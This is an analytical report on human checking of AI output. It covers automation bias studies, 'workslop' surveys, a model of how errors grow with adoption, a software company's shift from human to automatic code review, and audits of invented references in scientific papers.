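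People given no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. Those given biased recommendations favoured the same group as the tool up to 90% of the time. This happened whether the tool favoured White or non-White candidates, so participants' own prejudices do not easily explain the result. Some people were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant.

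This failure differs from accepting a wrong diagnosis because the candidates were equally qualified, so nothing in the résumés gave participants a reason to reject the ones the tool recommended. Each person also saw only four scenarios, not all of them biased, so they had little chance of noticing a pattern. Asking a person to approve each recommendation is therefore a weak safeguard against bias, even when that person is attentive and fair.

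### When people resisted bad advice

Experience only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

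This matters for organisations that use AI to produce more work than their experts can review. *'Like drinking from a firehose'* (Tate and Yang, 2026) warns that overloaded expert reviewers may resign, and that the junior colleagues who replace them may trust AI output more and approve it faster. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the mammogram study suggests that replacing reviewers in this way would let more errors through.

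A warning about a particular output can also help. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the judgment of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

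The doctors saw both cues together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The traffic light also gave them new information, and they may have done better by following the other three models rather than by thinking harder about the case. That would still help patients, but the benefit would shrink when all the models made the same mistake.

Another approach is to make output slightly harder to accept. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment in which deliberately adding friction to the review process made reviewers more accurate without significantly slowing them down. In the hiring study, participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before screening résumés were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

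Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring than the laboratory results. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A program was little better than chance at distinguishing notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The two sets of notes also showed no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatments. These doctors saw their patients in person and could form their own view, while participants in most experiments had only a written case. But the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show how many the doctors would have caught.

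Resisting advice is only useful if people can tell which advice is bad, since a doctor who ignored every recommendation would also miss the good ones. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it. The doctors who used the model may have gained so little because they dismissed good advice, or because their questions produced worse answers than the researchers obtained.

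### Where to look and when to stop

Even a motivated expert who checks AI output has no obvious point at which to stop. People who write a report generally know when it is good enough, but people who check one do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh calls this problem the "verification burden", a term for which she cites a paper from a 2026 information-systems conference.

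Suppose a memo makes 20 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that the memo contains at least one error is 18%. After an officer has checked ten claims and found no errors, the chance of an error in the other ten is still almost 10%. The eleventh claim is as likely to be wrong as the first was, so it is just as worth checking, but ten clean results will probably have made the officer feel that the memo is sound.

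People also remember what they have produced themselves much better than what they have only read, according to an analysis of 86 studies cited by Feigh. An officer who researched the memo would know which figure came from a weak source, but one who receives a finished draft has to work that out. Text that is easy to read also tends to seem more credible, so a model's fluency can make its errors harder to notice.

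An officer who finds an error has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research that found people are less likely to fix a mistake they have identified if fixing it takes more effort. Some errors may therefore get through after someone has seen them. She also cites a study in which seeing an AI system's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones, where they needed the most help.

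Being responsible for the result adds to the strain on the people who check it. The cognitive engineer David Woods described in 1985 how a person remains responsible for the result even when an automated system does much of the work. Feigh argues that employers who hold workers accountable for AI-assisted output must also give them the time, training and authority to check it.

### Workslop

People who skip a check often leave the checking to someone else. This happens with "workslop", AI-made work that looks finished but lacks substance, such as a long briefing that never answers the question. The sender saves time, but the recipient has to work out what it means, find the errors or ask for a new version.

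The total time lost to an unclear document depends on how many people receive it. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes this point about scientific papers. An author has to set out an argument clearly only once, but if the author does it badly, every reader has to reconstruct the claims and evidence. If 20 colleagues each spend 15 minutes puzzling over a memo, they lose five hours between them, which the sender might have prevented with half an hour's checking.

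The most widely quoted figures on workslop come from a survey by BetterUp, which sells workplace coaching, and Stanford researchers. Of 1,150 office workers, 40% had encountered workslop, and dealing with it took them 3.4 hours a month, according to Futurism. The survey estimates the cost to an organisation with 10,000 workers at $8.1 million. That is roughly the cost of 4,000 affected workers each losing 3.4 hours a month for a year, at $50 an hour, so the total adds no evidence to the two survey answers.

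Those answers are fairly weak evidence. Recipients decided for themselves what counted as workslop and may have blamed AI for poor work that a colleague wrote unaided. The figures also leave out the time bad memos wasted before AI and the time senders now save. Taken at face value, 3.4 hours is about 2% of a working month for those affected, a real but modest loss of time.

People are also poor judges of how AI affects their time. In a 2025 randomised trial that Feigh cites, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown may have disappeared. But the developers' mistaken belief is a reason to doubt any survey that asks workers to estimate hours.

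The same caution applies to a larger figure from Glean, which sells AI software to businesses. Workers in its survey reported spending 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", according to People Matters. Glean's definition includes giving an AI tool background information as well as reviewing and correcting its output, so not all of the 6.4 hours went to checking.

The surveys are better evidence that workslop exists, and that managers as well as staff send it, than of how large the problem is. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that 40% of workslop passed between colleagues at the same level, 18% went from staff to their managers, and 16% from managers to their teams. A manager's approval therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a document.

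### A reason to hide the use of AI

A third of the people who had received workslop also said they were less likely to want to work with the sender again, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside*. That could be a reaction to bad work, but Meyers and colleagues (2026) found that supervisors trusted employees less when AI had played a part in their work.

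Employees who disclose that they used AI may lose some of their supervisor's trust, even if they used it well. This gives them a reason to say nothing and keep both the trust and the time they saved. The most careful employees have as much reason to hide their use as anyone else, unless supervisors can see how carefully they checked the output.

Hiding the use of a model changes what reviewers look for. A manager who believes a colleague wrote a report unaided can reasonably assume the colleague has at least seen the articles it cites, so the manager might check the argument and the spelling but not whether the articles exist. A reader who knows a model drafted the report has a reason to look them up. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-made materials in a university course, offers some support for this. Students' accounts suggest that simply learning the materials were AI-made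 prompted them to look more closely.

Hidden use can also make checking seem pointless. In the council example, checking was worthwhile when the error rate was above about 5.6%. Suppose the assistant drafts half the replies, with an error rate of 8%, and staff write the other half, with an error rate of 2%. If labels show which replies the assistant drafted, a manager will check those and leave the rest. Without labels, the manager sees only the average error rate of 5% and checks none of the replies.

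Supervisors are sometimes right to distrust employees who disclose AI use, since some do use it to avoid effort. But if supervisors penalise every disclosure, employees will disclose less often, including in the cases that most need a second look. An "AI-assisted" label alone will also become less useful as more people use AI, because it will appear on almost everything. Reviewers would learn more from a note of who checked the document and which claims they checked.

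## From an error rate to an amount of harm: what growth in use does

How well people check is only one of the things that determine how much harm a model's errors do. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, adapt NIST's definition of risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. For a tool that people use many times, that probability has two parts, the chance of an error and the chance that nobody catches it. Multiplying by the number of uses gives a total:

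expected harm = uses × error rate × share uncaught × cost per uncaught error

Suppose the council's assistant drafts 1,000 replies a month, 8% of them contain an error, and staff catch 80% of the errors. Use then grows fourfold. A better model halves the error rate, but staff are busier and catch only 70% of the errors.

| | Before | After | After, with uncaught errors held level |
|---|---|---|---|
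| Replies a month | 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Error rate | 8% | 4% | 1.33% |
| Errors | 80 | 160 | 53 |
| Share uncaught | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| Uncaught errors | 16 | 48 | 16 |

Uncaught errors triple from 16 to 48, because use quadruples, the error rate halves, and the share of errors that staff miss rises from 20% to 30% (4 × ½ × 1.5 = 3). If staff had kept catching 80%, the number would only have doubled, to 32. To keep it at 16 despite the weaker checks, the error rate would have to fall to a sixth of its original level.

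Yet the chance that a reply contains an uncaught error has dropped from 1.6% to 1.2%. That percentage matters to someone deciding whether to trust a single letter, but the office that handles complaints has three times as many mistakes to correct.

The cost in the formula has to be the average over the errors that get through, not over all replies. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 unchecked replies are routine, with a 1% error rate and a cost of £10 per error. The other 100 concern benefits, with a 10% error rate and a cost of £500 per error. The expected harm is £90 plus £5,000, or £5,090. Averaging the cost per error over all 1,000 replies gives £59, and multiplying that by the overall error rate of 1.9% and the number of replies gives only about £1,100. Harm can therefore grow while the average error rate falls, if people start to use a model for work where it does badly and mistakes are expensive.

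### Wide use and fast use

The formula has no term for time. If the council took ten years instead of one to reach 4,000 replies, it would still end up with 48 uncaught errors a month, unless the delay had changed one of the other numbers. Faster adoption adds to the harm only where something that reduces harm, mainly checking, takes time to build. An organisation may need months to hire reviewers, train staff or agree on which documents need a second reader.

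A simple model illustrates the effect, though it is not a measurement of any real workplace. Suppose that use doubles every T years, and that checks today cover only as much use as there was k years ago. Use was then 2^(−k/T) of today's level, so the share of use without checks is

1 − 2^(−k/T)

Suppose checks cover only as much use as there was a year earlier, and catch 80% of the errors in the use they cover. If use doubles every year, half of it is unchecked and 60% of all errors go uncaught. If use doubles every two years, 29% of it is unchecked and 43% of errors go uncaught. If checks kept pace with use, 20% of errors would go uncaught.

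In this model, the unchecked share stays the same while use grows, but the number of unchecked outputs doubles each time use doubles. Once use stops growing, checks catch up within k years. The extra risk from fast adoption is therefore temporary, though it may last long enough to do a lot of damage. Some checks need no time to build. If a product automatically looks up every reference it gives, k is close to zero for fabricated references, and fast adoption adds no extra risk of that fault.

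### New users and untested tasks

Fast growth also changes who uses a model. If the number of users doubles every year and nobody stops, half of them have less than a year's experience. Inexperience is not always bad, since some people check less as they get used to AI. It matters more when a model lets people produce work in a subject they don't know well enough to judge.

In software, for example, the ability to evaluate and debug AI output is concentrated among experienced developers, according to research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). At the company studied in that paper, managers who adopted AI produced about 86% more code, more than twice the increase for any group of engineers. This is probably because AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. The study does not report whether their code was worse, and some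 of them may be former engineers who can check it well.

People also try models on new kinds of work before anyone has tested them there. Success on one task is weak evidence about a similar one, because models can do difficult work well and then fail at something that looks easier. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reworded the questions in several standard tests and found that this alone could change whether a model answered correctly. Of the questions the typical model originally got right on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, it got 18% wrong in at least one reworded version, and the range across models was 8% to 82%. Of the questions it originally got wrong, it got 64% right in at least one other version. A test score can therefore be fair on average and still be a poor guide to whether a model will answer a particular person's question correctly.

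### Why a successful trial is not enough

Organisations often try a tool on a few cases before they rely on it, and a small error rate can easily go unnoticed in so few cases. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance that it gets 20 cases right in a row is 0.97^20, or 54%. A council that used the model to draft 4,000 replies a month after a perfect trial would have about 120 faulty drafts to catch each month.

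In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured the gap between occasional and consistent success. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested 18 models repeatedly.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when a model got credit for a family of questions only if it was right across repeated tries and variants. All five scored 100% when one success among several attempts was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so every time.

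At high volume, intermittent errors are harder to manage than consistent ones. If a model always misreads a certain form, staff can learn to process that form by hand, but if it misreads the form once in 30 attempts, a successful test doesn't show that the next attempt will be correct. With agents, one wrong step can also spoil the whole result. A ten-step task in which each step has an independent 97% chance of success will succeed only 74% of the time unless something corrects the errors along the way.

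Kelly and colleagues' test exaggerates how often the best models fail at ordinary office work, because it kept only starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a council that uses a model only to draft letters would avoid most of these errors. The results for smaller models are more worrying. The gap between occasional and consistent success was about 8 percentage points for the best of the 18 models and 80 for the worst, and an organisation with a lot of work has the most reason to choose a cheap model.

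### How quickly workplaces are adopting AI

The US Census Bureau runs the most regular official survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reports that 24.6% of businesses had used AI in some part of their work in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Use was higher among firms with at least 250 employees, averaging 40.7% over the latest six surveys, as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

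At that pace, the share of businesses using AI would double in about 21 months. If checks ran a year behind, a third of use would be unchecked under the lag model. This is only a rough guide, because the number of firms using AI can grow at a very different rate from the number of things they use it for.

The longer trend is hard to interpret because the Bureau has changed its question twice. It used to ask only about AI in producing goods and services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use on that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence", to comply with an executive order, with a note that this was formerly called AI. The first result under the new wording was 24.2%, and the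 next, for the fortnight to 1 November, was 25.0%.

Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, which handles business spending and whose customers may not be typical.

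Much of the disagreement comes from how businesses are counted. The Census figure counts a shop with three employees the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Most of the firms using AI (57%) used it in no more than three business functions, most often sales and marketing.

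The same paper found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms. So in at least 5% of firms, workers were using AI even though the firm reported no use in any business function. Those firms are unlikely to have rules for checking the output.

Businesses have predicted their own AI adoption fairly accurately, which gives them a chance to prepare. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that over 20% expected to use AI in the first half of 2026, and 21.7% were using it by the end of June. Adoption may since have been slightly faster than planned. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found that between 20% and 23% expected to be using AI within six months, and by October the share using it was above that range.

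### What large companies disclose about their safeguards

There is much less evidence on safeguards than on adoption. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined what the world's largest listed companies publicly acknowledge about AI risks. They searched 539 annual reports and other documents from the top 100 companies by market value and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model classified the relevant passages against a list of 24 risks, and people reviewed every classification.

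Of the top 100 companies, 32% did not acknowledge any AI risk. For the top 1,000, the researchers estimate 62%, with a plausible range of 54% to 70%. Discrimination was the risk companies acknowledged most often, at 41% of the top 100 and about 19% of the top 1,000. Only 16% of the top 100 and about 9% of the top 1,000 acknowledged that AI can unintentionally produce or spread false information, a category that covers both fabrication and misrepresentation. Experts in a related study put false information among the five risks likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030. Only 6% of the top 100 mentioned overreliance and unsafe use, the category closest to automation bias, in their documents.

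These figures don't show how many companies manage the risks, because a company may check its AI output carefully without saying so publicly, or publish a paragraph about responsible AI and do little. In the top 100, 71 companies reported some action to reduce AI risks, slightly more than the 68 that acknowledged any specific risk. Companies rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match an action to a risk, so the researchers report only the total. That total doesn't show how many companies train staff to check output, have a written policy, or measure what their checks catch.

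Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that safeguards are keeping up everywhere. The largest companies have the most staff to deal with such risks, and investors and regulators give these companies the most reason to discuss the risks. The researchers estimated that acknowledgement was only about half as common among companies ranked 101 to 1,000 as in the top 100. The study did not cover smaller firms, which make up most of the businesses in the Census survey.

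### The case that risk does not grow

The most direct objection is that errors become rarer as models improve, as a year of benchmark results shows. The fourfold growth in the council example is also much faster than the growth in official adoption figures. The share of US businesses using AI grew by 42% between November 2025 and October 2026. If total use grew at the same rate and checks stayed equally effective, a 30% fall in the error rate would have been enough to keep the number of uncaught errors level.

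Growth within firms makes that calculation too generous. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. But spending is a poor measure of use, because newer ways of working need far more computing per task. Code changes per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period. Testing the first factor in the formula requires counts of finished outputs, which few organisations publish.

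Counting the mistakes people would have made can also reverse the result. In the council example, 1.2% of the AI-drafted replies still had an error after checking. Suppose 2% of replies written by staff had an uncaught error. If staff would have written all 4,000 themselves, AI has reduced uncaught errors from 80 to 48. Chatbots also do better than ordinary search in this kind of comparison when people use them to test false news stories, and they could do better in many offices.

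The answer changes if AI is used for work that nobody would otherwise have done. If staff had time to write only 1,000 replies, they would have sent 20 with errors, so AI has added 28 errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the 3,000 extra replies, most of which are correct. Residents who would have received no answer may well prefer one with a 1.2% risk of error. But 3,000 extra reports that no one needed bring little benefit, and each one still takes time to check.

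Many people also doubt that use is spreading as fast as headlines suggest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations need time to change how they work. On this view, the caution that slows adoption also gives people time to build checks, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

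Several findings support them. About three-quarters of US businesses still do not report using AI. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In the Census supplement, 66% of users relied on AI only to assist with tasks, so a person could notice a mistake. Li and colleagues also found wide awareness of hallucination, the main fault, among 960 Americans.

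Slow average adoption is reassuring about the economy as a whole, but less so about the places where use is concentrated. In the Census supplement, 50% to 60% of very large firms in information, finance and professional services used AI. One company's checks could fall well behind its use of AI even if most other companies had barely started using it.

### A company that doubled its output

The study by He and colleagues covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, made by 802 developers at one such company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer got accepted.

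The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. AI alone accounts for an increase of about 1.5 to 2.1 times. The estimate is a range because the researchers could not tell how much of the rise shared by all developers was due to AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The changes had also become larger, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces.

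This is the strongest evidence against the claim that fast adoption must bring more errors per output. If the new code had often broken things, developers should have had to undo more of it, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

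The researchers estimate that with AI, each developer produced about 1.8 times as many pull requests and 1.4 times as many reverts. As in the council example, the number of reverts rose even though the rate fell, here by about a fifth.

Reverts also measure only errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo. A change that crashes the product will probably be reversed within hours, but a wrong rounding rule or a security weakness may stay in the code for years. The researchers had no data on defects, failures that affected customers, or how hard the code will be to maintain. Developers opened 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, but it is unclear from the study whether these repaired old faults or new ones. The company may also have used AI first for safer changes. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but do not rule out problems that take longer to appear.

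Human review did not keep up with the growth in pull requests, which increased 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers increased only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

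Automatic review filled much of the gap. Its coverage rose from about 19% to 84% of pull requests, and it overtook human review within months of the target's announcement. In the lag model, k was long for human checks and short for automatic ones. If the automatic reviewers catch as many faults as people did, the company lost little by the change. The revert figures are consistent with that, but a more direct test would be to plant known faults in the code and compare how many each kind of reviewer finds.

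The company was unusually well placed, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so other firms may find the change harder. But the shift away from human review also appears outside the company. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied AI-written pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. Human-written pull requests in the same projects were more likely to get a human reviewer.

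Automatic review also leaves work for people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that it removes the difficulty of reviewing more code, though heavy workloads may have led teams to adopt it. In the study's survey, 89% of developers said they check whether the AI reviewer's comments are valid.

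## Invented references in scientific papers: the best-measured case

The company that doubled its output could count only the errors that someone noticed and reversed. With scientific references, researchers can also count errors that nobody caught, because they can check whether a cited article exists by searching large databases that list most of the academic literature. They can run the same check on papers from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which gives them a baseline that studies of news answers or case notes lack.

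About one in four references in medical journals contains an error, such as a misspelt name or a wrong year, according to earlier reviews cited in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. A careful count of invented references has to separate these errors from references to articles that don't exist. It also leaves out real articles cited for claims they don't support. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, calls such citations the bigger problem, but they are much harder to detect.

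### Counting titles that match nothing

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checking 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Three of their four sources hold preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and the researchers used a random tenth of its recent papers.

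A program extracted the title of each reference and searched for it in two open databases, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed references to news articles and other non-academic sources, which left 2.33% unmatched. Correcting badly extracted titles reduced this to 1.54%. The researchers then searched Google Scholar for the rest.

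Some real works fail to match even after all this, for example because they appeared in an obscure journal, so Zhao and colleagues estimate the total number of invented references instead of labelling individual ones. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. They take the November 2022 share as the normal level of error, adjust for changes in where the cited works appeared, and count any later excess as invented. If, for example, 1.0% of references failed to match in November 2022 and 1.4% of 800,000 references failed in a later month, the estimate for that month would be 0.4%, or 3,200 invented references.

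The results for August 2025 were:

| Archive | Invented share of references | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

A change in which papers had usable reference data could explain part of the rise to SSRN's high rate. The figures imply only about 40,000 SSRN references that month, compared with an average of nearly 400,000 a month over the whole period.

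The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025. The figure is less precise than it looks because they projected the last months of the year from an exponential curve. They consider it conservative. The study's supplement, *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, explains that they left out the 18.2% of references that had no title and counted a title as real if at least three Google Scholar records mentioned it, even when nobody could find the work itself.

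Invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references matched nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half matched nothing rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that many authors accept a few bad suggestions without looking them up. If the invented references came mainly from a few people posting wholly machine-made papers, the share of papers with at least half of their references unmatched should have risen much more.

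### Who cites invented work, and who gets the credit

To test whether invented references are linked to AI use, Zhao and colleagues ran a sample of arXiv abstracts through Pangram, a program that estimates how much AI helped write a text. Subfields with higher scores had more invented references. The correlation was 0.441, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so estimated AI use accounts for about 19% of the variation between subfields (the correlation squared). Pangram makes mistakes, which usually weaken a correlation, so the real link may be stronger. Individual papers with higher scores also had more invented references.

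Authors who cited invented work tended to be less experienced. The researchers compared last-named authors whose papers had unmatched references with those whose similar papers had none, and adjusted for ordinary matching errors. Those who cited invented work had published about 62% fewer papers before 2023 on arXiv and bioRxiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references, perhaps because fewer people read the reference list.

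By 2025 these authors were publishing about as much as the comparison group. Zhao and colleagues attribute this partly to language models. That is plausible, but researchers who had published little before 2023 would probably have narrowed the gap anyway as their careers progressed.

The names in invented references also follow patterns. Many are made up, but those that matched real researchers in the field belonged to people with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. Invented references also credited authors with male names more often, by 6.4 percentage points, though the researchers who measured this call the evidence only suggestive.

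A citation to a paper that doesn't exist probably does little for a famous scientist's career. But the real references in the same papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If models suggested many of those too, the effect on scientific credit could be much larger, because real references vastly outnumber invented ones.

### What got past moderators and journals

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts rejected by the volunteer moderators who screen papers before they appear on arXiv. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv passed moderation. Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so this figure is weak evidence of how many invented references they would find if they did.

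Journals removed few of the invented references from the papers they published. The researchers checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had contained unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

That sample excludes manuscripts that journals rejected. Naddaf and Quill (2026) report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* news feature, that one company's checking tool flags about ten times as many references in submissions as in published papers. One journal editor told them she had rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Journals therefore seem to reject many of the worst manuscripts but seldom correct the reference lists of those they accept.

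In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by scientific impact had markedly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth had markedly more, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

### A second count, about twenty times lower

A separate audit in *The Lancet* found the same upward trend but far fewer invented references. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, examined 2.5 million biomedical papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one invented reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and early February 2026. In total, they found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers.

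In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. They could check about 39 references per paper over the whole study, which gives a rate of about 0.013% of references, or one in 7,700. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central in August 2025 was about twenty times as high, at 0.27%, or one in 370.

The main reason is probably that Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a number the database assigns to each article it lists. An article that doesn't exist has no such number, so an invented reference could enter their count only if a person or software had attached a real article's number to it. A reader's comment below Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggests that publishers' matching software often does this by mistake. Zhao and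 colleagues searched by title, so they could also detect invented references without a number.

The references without an identifier made up 23% of the total, or 11 to 12 per paper. The two rates would roughly agree if a little over 1% of these references were invented. Most are websites, books and reports, but an invented article would usually be in this group too, so that rate is possible.

The two methods also err in opposite directions. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as invented only if they could not find it in any of four databases. Human reviewers agreed with their system on 91% of the cases they examined, but nobody measured how many fakes it missed, so the count is best read as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if real works that are hard to match, such as very recent ones, became more common in reference lists after 2022. The evidence that the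 rate of invented references rose is stronger than the evidence for any specific rate.

Naddaf and Quill's own analysis adds a third estimate. They worked with Grounded AI, which sells reference-checking software, to screen just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference seemed to cite a work that does not exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times the share Topaz and colleagues found for 2025, though their study covered only biomedicine and this one covered all subjects. If the rate held for all of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference. The true number could be higher, because the journalists did not examine a few hundred other publications in the sample that also looked suspicious.

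### When the detector makes the error

Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's software rated most suspicious, 22 turned out to have genuine references. False alarms are a serious problem when invented references are rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 references are invented, and a program finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms, more than three for every invented reference.

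Available tools do much worse than that on difficult material. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 104 references checked by hand. The tool that found the most problems flagged 32 of the 33 faulty references, but also 36 of the 71 sound ones.

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. After a reader's question prompted him to check the result, he withdrew it in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) because his program was faulty. The program had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces joined some articles' identifiers to the text after them. These identifiers did not open anything, so the program recorded the references as fake. It had also treated fragments of tables as references and extracted nothing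 from 16 of the 50 papers.

İlter then took the reference lists from the authors' source files and examined the doubtful cases himself, with help from an AI assistant. He found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 were among the 939 citations that the original program had flagged.

İlter's findings give a reason to distrust any audit that has no baseline and no manual check, but they don't overturn the evidence of a rise. A constant rate of false alarms would not affect Zhao and colleagues' estimate, because they subtract the pre-ChatGPT rate. An error that grew over time would affect it, and their PDF extraction for part of arXiv carries some of that risk. İlter's rate of 0.14% is well below their 0.39% for arXiv, but his sample is small and 11 of his 13 fakes came from two papers, so one more such paper could have changed his result considerably.

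Nine of İlter's 13 fakes combined parts of real publications, such as a genuine system's name with the wrong authors and an altered title. Two even carried the correct identifier of the paper they distorted, so anyone who followed the link would have reached a real article on the right topic. Sometimes a real name in a fake reference leads to its discovery. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the cited work because the reference was a garbled version of one of his preprints. One of the dental paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a language model had suggested the reference, and the journal corrected it two months after Cabanac reported it.

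### How far adoption explains the rise

Language models are very probably the main cause of the rise in unmatched references. They are known to invent references when asked for sources, the share of unmatched references was stable before ChatGPT, and it has risen fastest where AI-assisted writing is most common. But none of this proves where any particular reference came from, and other causes may have contributed.

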